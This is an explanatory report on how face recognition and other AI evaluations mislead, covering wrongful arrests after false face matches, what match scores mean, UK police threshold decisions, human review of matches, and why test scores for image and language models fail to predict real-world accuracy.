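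A useful image check would have to predict recognition errors specifically, and it is difficult to choose what to measure. A check for blur and resolution would pass a sharp photograph of somebody in sunglasses. General measures of picture quality can also mislead. Hurtik and Sochor tested two common measures of how closely a compressed picture resembles the original, and found that neither reliably predicted the equal error rate for pictures compressed to 1,024 bytes. One did when they left out two formats with incomplete results, but the other, which imitates human perception, still did not.

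Tian and colleagues recovered about 38% of the accuracy lost to sunglasses, without retraining the algorithm, by adding artificial sunglasses to every picture in the database so that both sides of the comparison had them. They also found that sunglasses were very rare in existing training data and that adding more examples greatly reduced errors.

Another approach is to look for signs that the top result is wrong. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, used the fact that many databases hold several photographs of each person. If the top result is the right person, that person's other photographs should rank near the top, whereas those of a stranger who happened to have a similar beard or expression should rank much lower. The researchers trained a small neural network to judge, from the ranks of three other photographs of the top-ranked person, whether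 the person being searched for was in the database.

For Black men, the network was right 98% of the time with good photographs, 97% with blurred ones and 93% with low-resolution ones. A threshold was right about 72% of the time in each case, but Bhatta and colleagues had chosen a very strict one that rejected many people who were in the database, so the comparison is too favourable to the network. Pangelinan and colleagues' threshold was right 99.8% of the time on good photographs from the same collection, using the same type of algorithm.

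The method also depends on a good face recognition algorithm. With FaceNet, an older one, it scored only about 50% to 54% on low-resolution images, which is close to guessing. It uses a separately trained network for each demographic group and each kind of damage, so an operator would have to identify both before using it.

Pangelinan and colleagues avoid this with a method they call *identity consensus*. They trained ten copies of AdaFace on the same data, starting each from different random values, and ran every search on all ten. They accepted a result only if every copy ranked the same person first. The copies should agree when the person is in the database, but should match someone who isn't to different strangers.

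At 18 by 18 pixels, all ten copies agreed on a result in 84% of searches for men in the database and 3% of searches for men who were not in it. The best threshold accepted results in 90% and 11% of these searches, respectively. At 14 by 14 pixels, consensus among the copies accepted 33% and 1.6%, compared with 64% and 35% for the best threshold. When all ten copies agreed on a result for a man in the database, it was the right man at least 97% of the time, even with the smallest images. Consensus accepted fewer strangers partly because it was stricter, and a stricter threshold would also have accepted fewer. But unlike the best threshold, consensus doesn't need to be adjusted for image quality.

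On good photographs, consensus was worse than an ordinary threshold. It accepted about 6% of searches for men who were not in the database, compared with 0.2% for the threshold. With two copies instead of ten, consensus accepted 35% to 40% of these searches. An operator could use a threshold for clear images and consensus for poor ones, but would need an image-quality check to choose between them.

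The tests covered only Black men, and the largest database held about 52,000 images. The UK's police database has 19 million, so there are many more chances for all ten copies to pick the same lookalike. The copies may also make the same mistakes because they share a design and training data.

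## What happened when police relied on false face matches?

Police have a chance to catch a false face match before it harms anyone. In at least 15 known cases in the United States, they missed the mistake and arrested someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

### Arrests in Detroit and Jacksonville

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours after a face search wrongly returned his photograph and a photo line-up seemed to confirm the match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida, a civil rights organisation, gives this account in its *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over a later arrest. The complaint gives no match score for Williams and does not describe the source image. Detroit police had made the same mistake with Michael Oliver in 2019, and they made it again with Porcha Woodruff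 in 2023, more than two years after national news outlets reported Williams's arrest. The city now forbids arrests based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

The lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A police officer took two photographs of a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. In both, the man's face was blurry, turned to one side and partly in shadow. The ACLU believes that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted these photographs to FACES, a Florida system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match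 on facial features".

The officer telephoned Dillon, who said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The restaurant's manager had described the man who spoke to the girl as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. According to the ACLU, the officer left all of this out of his application for an arrest warrant. He also never requested the restaurant's payment or mobile-ordering records, and nobody showed the girl photographs. Police showed a line-up to the manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. More than two months had passed since the incident, and she had been too busy that night to follow what the man said to the girl.

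Dillon spent the night in jail after a sheriff's deputy arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. The complaint gives only Dillon's side, and some of its claims, such as which pictures the sergeant submitted, are based on belief rather than documents. Jacksonville Beach police replied that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to issue a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered him a face match as the grounds for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

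Waters said this in 2025. Early the next year, Jalil Richardson went to jail over a case from Waters's office, as Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes. Somebody had sold a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park, and investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing a photo line-up to the witness and his brother.

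Richardson spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that it is "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor".

### What does a 93% match mean?

Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports the sergeant's "93% match" as "93 percent confidence" that Dillon was the suspect. But the figure is a similarity score. To turn it into a probability, police would also need to know how often strangers reach that score and how many strangers the software compared.

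Let N be the number of images in the database, and f the share of strangers' images that score at least 93% against the probe image. Let π be the probability that the culprit is in the database, and assume that he always reaches the score if he is. Over many such searches, the share of the people reaching the score who are the right person is

π / (π + N × f).

The table shows the result for 38.5 million images, assuming a 50% chance that the culprit is among them. The values of f are only illustrative.

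| Strangers' images that score 93% or more | Strangers expected to reach it in one search | Share of people reaching it who are the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 38.5 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 56% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.04 | 93% |

A 93% match score would mean a 93% chance that the two images show the same person only if about one stranger's image in a billion scored that high. The highest-scoring candidate is more likely to be the culprit than the others who score that high, but is always the wrong person if the culprit is not in the database. A list of the other candidates and their scores would have given the investigating officer some idea of how common such scores were, but the ACLU believes the sergeant did not provide one.

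### Why can a line-up repeat the error?

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of innocent people, called *fillers*, who look similar to the suspect. If the witness picks the suspect, the strength of that evidence is

P(witness picks the suspect, if guilty) / P(witness picks the suspect, if innocent).

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through a car registration, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the five fillers do. A witness who always picks somebody would then choose an innocent suspect one time in six, so a guilty suspect is 4.8 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one.

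A face search, by contrast, selects people because they look like the culprit. The fillers resemble the suspect's photograph, so an innocent suspect found by a face search is usually the person in the line-up who looks most like the culprit. If witnesses pick him 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.3, and even a completely certain witness adds almost no evidence to the original match.

The ACLU of Florida slightly overstates the problem when it argues that such an identification "merely repeats" the match. A witness with a good memory could still reject everyone in the line-up, which would be a useful warning. But the warrant application for Dillon presented the match and the line-up as if they were separate evidence. Jacksonville Beach's policy told officers to make their own identification but did not explain what would count as one, so an officer could easily think a line-up was enough.

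Licence plate records and time cards are better checks because they do not depend on appearance. In both Jacksonville cases, such records suggested that the suspect was not the culprit.

### Which failures led to Dillon's arrest?

The poor pictures may have contributed to the false match, since blur can cause a stranger to rank above the right person. The size of the database may have contributed too, because it made a close lookalike more likely. If the man in the pictures was not in FACES, a sharper picture could not have produced the right name, but with a strict enough threshold the system might have returned no match.

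A weak algorithm is a less obvious explanation. FACES uses algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Idemia's algorithm did very well in the British test, but that test used clear photographs, and FACES may use a different version.

Ordinary enquiries could have cleared Dillon, whatever caused the false match. Without that match, police would have had no reason to suspect him. If the warrant application had included the licence plate evidence and the manager's description, the judge might have refused it. If avoiding either failure would have prevented the arrest, their contributions cannot be divided into shares that add up to 100%, so no one can assign most of the blame to the investigation and the rest to the software.

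Somebody with access to FACES could still learn more by repeating the search with frames from the original video, a stricter threshold or a smaller database. If only one of these changes removed Dillon's name from the results, that change could have prevented the match. Defendants may struggle to get the records for such tests. Florida police arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale after a FACES search with a poor photograph. He said the match was false, but courts did not give him enough access to the system's records to challenge it.

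### What the count of wrongful arrests leaves out

The ACLU had counted 15 cases by June 2026. In more than half, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo line-up. The true number could be much higher, because some people may never learn that a face search led police to them, and cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the first public reports appeared in April 2026.

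The count also cannot be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches across the country lead to an arrest, or how many of those arrests are mistaken. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. A rising count could reflect worse software, more searches or more attention from journalists. For the same reason, the count cannot be used to tell whether police make such mistakes more often with face recognition than with witnesses alone.

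### Why British police lowered their threshold again

A National Physical Laboratory review for the Home Office found that the Police National Database's facial recognition software was more likely to return wrong candidates for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. UK police chiefs learned of this in September 2024. In response, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, according to council documents that Liberty Investigates saw.

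The higher threshold also reduced the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14%. At about 25,000 searches a month, the number returning potential matches would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council lowered the threshold again. A later inspection found that chief constables learned of the increase in November 2024 and that the council reversed it the same month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Liberty Investigates says the reversal came in the month after the increase. The Home Office and the council refused to tell its reporters which threshold police now use.

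The forces had reason for concern, because the strictest setting in the laboratory's test missed some people even in clear photographs and would probably miss more in security camera images. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads police lost, because many of the lost candidates may have been wrong. To judge the change, police needed to follow up a sample of searches and count how many of the lost candidates were the right person.

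The Home Office defended the system by saying that trained officers carefully review the results before police take further action. The protection this review gives depends on how often people recognise a false match.

### When do people catch a false match?

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 people with no training in comparing faces. The researchers used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy to compare good photographs of about 2,000 people. They chose pairs of strangers that the algorithms scored high enough to count as matches. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing strangers and three showing the same person, without seeing the algorithm's result.

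The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass a loose threshold (a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% of those that would pass a strict one (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million). A strict threshold removes the strangers who are easy to tell apart and leaves the closest lookalikes, whom people also struggle to distinguish. The volunteers also failed to recognise about a third of the true matches.

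A strict threshold still prevents far more errors than it adds. In a million comparisons between strangers, about 900 scores fall in the loose range and 9 in the strict one. If the volunteers' error rates applied throughout each range, reviewers would wrongly accept about 77 of the 900 false matches in the loose range and 2 of the 9 in the strict one. With the British forces' lower threshold, reviewers therefore see false matches that are easier to reject, but many more of them.

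People accepted the hardest false matches from one of the four algorithms nearly twice as often as those from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider both an algorithm's accuracy and how well people can check its errors. But each algorithm's result in the strict range comes from only three pairs of faces, so a few unusually similar people could account for much of the difference.

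Errors could be more or less common in police work than in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers. But police images are often poor, large databases contain closer lookalikes, and an officer who has seen a "93% match" may be less willing to reject it. The volunteers also saw three times as many strangers as true matches, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

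### What the police inspectorate found

In the UK, an operator checks the search results before passing possible matches to the investigating officers, according to the parliamentary research service POST. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined how this works in practice and published its review in November 2026. Its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls face searches a potentially "valuable and proportionate" tool when police use them appropriately. The searches can quickly identify suspects, missing people and the dead, and they reduce the need to publish people's pictures in appeals for information.

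The inspectors also found problems at every stage. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some users submitted blurred images or images with several faces, which made the results less reliable. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Less experienced investigators were more likely to request face searches and understood the limits of those searches less well.

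A Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, published alongside the review, suggests that many lack training. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, Biometric Update reports. About a third wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure whether it does. Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey, so the figures may not represent the rest.

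The inspectors could not say for certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. By November 2025, the police chiefs' council had recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The campaign group Big Brother Watch lists wrongful arrests in Britain linked to face recognition, but it does not say which database the police searched. One of those arrested was Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours.

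The lack of official reports is weak evidence that such arrests are rare, because many forces do not check their own searches properly. Each force has to audit 1% of its face search records, but 22 forces sent in an incomplete return or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor. Forces also kept some custody images they should have deleted, so searches could still bring up the people in them.

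Poor records also make the benefits hard to measure. The inspectors found that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance, so the favourable view of the tool has little numerical support. One of their 16 recommendations is that police collect data on the results of searches by the end of 2027. If those data include whether each candidate was the right person, police could measure how many correct leads they would lose by setting a higher threshold.

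## Do test results predict performance after deployment?

Most British police forces have no good record of how often their face searches find the right person, so they have to judge the software largely by its test results. A test result estimates accuracy on inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. If a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions drawn at random from one source, its accuracy on further questions from that source is probably between 88% and 92%. This calculation doesn't estimate accuracy on questions from other sources or show whether a particular answer will be right.

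### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same test score can perform very differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on the usual test.

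A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program recognises animals from two clues, shape s and texture t, and that the clues have the same value in every training picture. The prediction

w × s + (1 − w) × t

is then equally accurate for any w. If a new camera changes the texture value by δ, the prediction shifts by (1 − w) × δ. A model that uses only shape is unaffected, while one that uses only texture takes the whole error. The training pictures give no reason to prefer either model, so the choice may depend on an accident such as the random numbers that start the training.

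D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. They also tuned 30 copies of a larger model that had already learned from 300 million other pictures. The table gives each set's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | 50 standard models | 30 larger models |
|---|---|---|
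| Ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All 50 standard models lost a great deal of accuracy on pixelated pictures, but some lost much more than others. If their accuracies followed a normal distribution, the best and worst models would typically be about half a percentage point apart on the ordinary test and 11 points apart on the pixelated one. Ordinary test scores had no clear correlation with accuracy on the pixelated pictures, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would not have helped. The test used the benchmark's most severe level of pixelation, and milder changes might have separated the models less.

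A good test score can mislead for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. The marks helped in both training and testing, so any model trained to score as well as possible would have used them. Retraining with another random seed would not fix this, but a test on unmarked moles would reveal it.

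The same team found signs of underspecification in medical software intended for real use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these images than on the ordinary test. In a similar experiment with a model for skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain, although D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. If it holds, a developer could retrain a product and get the same overall score, yet change how well it works for a particular group.

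Such differences can also be useful. The identity consensus method for poor face images relies on detecting disagreement between copies of one algorithm.

### Why do critics distrust the scores?

In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that face recognition tests misrepresent how the technology is used on the street. They object to the quality of the test images, the size of the databases and the mix of people.

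Their point about image quality has the best support, which comes from the experiments with blur, tiny faces and sunglasses. NIST has added webcam pictures to its main test, where they make up 14% of the images, but Canmetin and colleagues consider them much easier than surveillance footage.

NIST's mugshot test has up to 12 million faces, which is fewer than some systems search in real use. The UK's police database is larger, and some companies search hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet. But live police cameras usually compare faces with a list of a few thousand people, so in this respect the test is harder than their real use.

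Canmetin and colleagues note that the National Physical Laboratory's live test included few volunteers aged 12 to 18 and none under 12, even though live alerts have led police to stop schoolchildren. NIST found in 2019 that children have more false matches than middle-aged adults, so a test with so few of them probably understates their risk of a false match.

A test may also cover a different version of the software from the one in use. Police in New South Wales, Australia, used a Cognitec algorithm that they had installed in 2011 and never bought the later updates, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition*. In a 2024 NIST test, Cognitec's software made false matches almost seven times as often for West Africans as for Europeans. The police's version may have performed even worse, because older versions tend to have higher error rates.

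People also draw their own conclusions about a language model from the answers they have seen it give. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people's expectations of a model changed after they saw it answer a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions they could not answer. People can't safely assume that a language model that solves a hard equation can also do simple sums, as they nearly always could with a person.

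Researchers can also misjudge a model when they test it systematically. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. A model that correctly predicts people's known answers to a survey may therefore fail on a question that was not in the survey. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also unreliable.

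### When do scores carry over?

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues, compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar and new kinds of data. Models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the new data too, and the two scores, plotted against each other, often fell close to a line. A developer could then estimate a new model's accuracy on the new data from its score on the familiar data, if other models had already been tested on both. The relationship was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

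The table of image classifiers shows that this is compatible with the results on underspecification. The larger models beat the standard ones by 10 points on the ordinary test and also did better on all five harder tests. Ordinary scores therefore predicted which of two very different types of model would do better on the harder tests, but they could not predict this for copies whose scores were almost equal. A buyer choosing between several leading products with similar scores is closer to the second situation, and needs to test them under the conditions in which they will be used.

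A buyer also can't tell from a correct ranking how accurate a model will be. The larger models did better on pictures with altered contrast, but still got fewer than half of them right.

### Can anyone predict which answers will be wrong?

If a model gets 80% of a test right, the best guess from that average alone is that it has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly, however easy or hard the question is. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to make a separate prediction for each question instead.

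One study introduced 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For each of 15 language models, a statistical program then learned how the model's success or failure related to these ratings and to a measure of how easy the answer was to guess.

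The ratings can also explain why a model does well on one mathematics test and badly on another. In the version Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models has a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5, which means it succeeds about half the time on questions at that level. A typical question from the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K has a demand of 2, and the model got 90.5% of that benchmark right. It got only 13.3% right on a set of Olympiad problems with demands around 4 or 5 on several scales.

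The researchers measured the quality of their predictions with the AUROC:

AUROC = P(a question the model gets right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong).

Random guesses give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Predicting from the average score alone also gives 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance. The table shows results for questions from familiar tasks, from tasks held back from the program's training, and from whole benchmarks held back.

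| Language model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks were much better than chance but worse than for familiar tasks, especially for the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. A language model they trained to predict success directly from the question's text did as well on familiar tasks, but its average AUROC fell further on new benchmarks, to 0.69.

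Suppose a company refuses to let o1 answer the 20% of questions with the lowest predicted chance of success. The model got 84% of all the questions right. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, this rule would remove about 62% of the errors on familiar tasks and 42% on new benchmarks. Accuracy on the remaining questions would rise to about 93% and 89%, respectively, but most of the errors on new benchmarks would remain.

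Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the idea to coding agents, which work through a programming task in many steps. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The predicted chance of success is

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This allows a prediction for a new pairing of model and scaffold, as long as others have tested each of them separately.

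For new tasks from four known benchmarks, the best AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. For two benchmarks entirely new to the method, they were 0.70 and 0.74. On those two, using only each language model's past success rate gave 0.57 and 0.64, while a version that had already seen the results reached 0.91 on both. The method therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over past success rates. These AUROCs compare results from many agents, so they partly reflect knowing which agents are better and cannot be compared directly with those of Zhou and colleagues. The best predictions also used the correct solution to each task, which someone asking an agent for help would not have.

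Even a good prediction of difficulty can miss failures that depend on the particular attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines programs that monitor an agent and warn when it is about to fail. Their reported AUROCs are similar to those of a method that predicts failure from the task alone, before the agent starts. These programs may have learned mainly which tasks are hard, in which case they would be of little use when an agent goes wrong on an easy one.

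The same limit applies to changes of prompt format. The demand ratings describe what a question requires, which hardly changes when a colon replaces a space, so a prediction based on them would miss the format effects that Sclar and colleagues found. Romanou and colleagues attributed roughly half of the total variance to the prompt for most of their open models, and even a perfect predictor of difficulty could not explain that share.

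### How can a test reveal more?

Testers can report accuracy separately for each kind of input. An operator can then calculate the result for its own users:

accuracy in use = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …,

where each a is the accuracy on one kind of input and each w is that kind's share of real use. Suppose that a model gets 95% of clean questions right and 75% of questions with typos. A test with 5% typos gives a score of 94%. If half of the real users make typos, accuracy falls to 85%, although the model is the same and every figure in the test was correct. The method fails for kinds of input that the test left out, because no weight can make up for a missing a.

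For prompt formats, the equivalent is to test many prompts and report the whole range of results. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues called for this in *State of What Art?* (2024), after comparing 20 language models on 39 tasks with many wordings of the instructions. They recommend the best result as a measure for a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it, and the average for someone who wants a model that works well with varied wording.

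Testing every question with every prompt takes a lot of computation. PromptEval, a method by Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), tests only a small sample of the combinations and estimates the rest. It assumes that success depends on how well a prompt works and how hard a question is, much as the agent formula combines ability and difficulty. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts using only as many tests as it would take to run two prompts on every question. An operator could use that distribution to estimate, for example, the accuracy that 95 of the 100 prompts exceed.

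Worst-case figures are stricter, but they depend on which changes the tester tries. In experiments by Romanou and colleagues, even the most harmful padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point on average. The most harmful word-level change lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered them by 5.7 and 0.4 points. A buyer who tested only padding would have concluded that GPT-5 was the steadier model. A reported worst case also partly reflects chance, because the prompt with the lowest of many noisy scores would usually score higher if tested again.

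### What did Western Australia's trial measure?

Monitoring after release can include conditions that no tester thought of, but the results depend on what the operator counts. Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live face recognition from June to October 2026, with cameras on or near marked vans. The final figures, in the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, include nine wrong alerts. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of all scanned faces that led to a wrong alert. Wrong alerts made up 3.1% of all alerts.

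The table shows these figures alongside the police's interim results, from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, and an English force's results, from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per face | Wrong, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
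| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, 38 deployments | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

Somebody walking past the van had a 0.00065% chance, or roughly 1 in 150,000, of setting off a wrong alert with each scan. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts were wrong, which was about one time in 32. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls 0.00065% a "false match rate", but that term refers to single comparisons. The watchlist held about 4,000 people early in the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If it stayed that size, there was one false match in about 600 million comparisons.

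The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If r is the number of wrong alerts per face and c is the number of correct ones, then

share of alerts that are wrong = r / (r + c).

The Australian trial produced 283 correct alerts and nine wrong ones. In places with a tenth as many people from the watchlist, the same cameras would have produced about 28 correct alerts and still nine wrong ones, so 24% of the alerts would have been wrong. The Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, was closer to this scenario, as police scanned 223,749 faces there and got only 15 alerts. At the trial's overall rate of wrong alerts per face, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, or about 10%.

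Almost any facial recognition system looks accurate when every scanned face is counted. By this measure, Essex Police's system had a reported accuracy of 99.9997%, with one wrong alert. A system that never issued an alert would have missed the 60 people whom the police system correctly recognised, but it would still have been 99.98% accurate.

Critics of the Australian trial have proposed other measures. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, quoted in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), argues that the error rate will be known only when courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. But a court may acquit someone the camera correctly recognised, so convictions are a poor measure of recognition, though they are more relevant to whether the arrests were justified. Eurasia Review's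 *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* more usefully proposes that police publish wrong alerts per scan and per alert, the stops that follow, and any errors discovered later.

None of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest, according to the police commissioner, Col Blanch, but officers questioned each person, which can be unpleasant. In 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, after a wrong alert, in an encounter that Canmetin and colleagues describe as intimidating.

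### Do the field results answer the critics?

Essex's police force used Corsight's software, so its results allow a rough check of a laboratory forecast. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory's figures for that software imply about one false alert per 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800 images. Essex's lists held 1,322 people in total, so, assuming one image per person, the forecast for 383,356 faces would be at most about five false alerts. The force recorded one, so the forecast did not underestimate false alerts, although the force may have used a different threshold or an earlier version of the software.

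Other recent deployments also had few false alerts. In Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned the faces of 470,000 people with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. But an independent review of earlier trials in London could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, Canmetin and colleagues report.

Street conditions could still be harder than tests despite these low numbers, because with a fixed threshold, poor images mostly cause missed matches rather than false ones. Police can count false alerts because an officer checks each one, but they cannot count the wanted people whom the camera fails to recognise. The Australian figures therefore cannot show whether the system found nearly everyone on the watchlist who passed or only half of them.

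Police could measure missed matches by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras during ordinary deployments, including in rain and at night. The Western Australian force says that it reviews incorrect alerts after each deployment and will now evaluate the trial internally. As evidence of the system's accuracy, it cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory and NIST, which it accepts took place in "controlled environments". An evaluation could not measure missed matches without volunteers or a similar check.

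### Why is there no similar record for language models?

The studies of prompt format, irrelevant details and dialect are experiments, and none traces a failure in a deployed product to an incidental change. False face matches have led to wrongful arrests, but these studies document no similar harm from language models, so the size of the harm to users of those models remains unknown.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few people could notice one. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot sees only that answer. To tell whether a stray line break caused the error, they would have to send the question several times with and without it to rule out ordinary randomness. A wrongful arrest, by contrast, leaves court records and a person with a reason to complain.

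Incident databases can miss such failures for the same reason. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the Australian trial, *Western Australia Police Deploy Real-Time AI Facial Recognition Cameras* (2026), relies on a news article that reported no actual harm, so it covers possible future harm. A database that depends on news coverage is unlikely to include a wrong answer whose cause nobody investigated.

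A company that runs a chatbot could look for these errors itself. It could take a sample of real questions, send each one again in a different layout, and count how often the two answers disagree. If each question has a single right answer, at least one answer in every disagreeing pair is wrong. With a disagreement rate of d, therefore,

share of all answers that are wrong ≥ d / 2.

If the model answers 6% of the questions differently under the two layouts, at least 3% of its answers are wrong. The company can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. Resending some questions unchanged would show how much of the disagreement comes from randomness. Comparing layouts cannot find questions that the model gets wrong in the same way under both, so the true error rate may be much higher.
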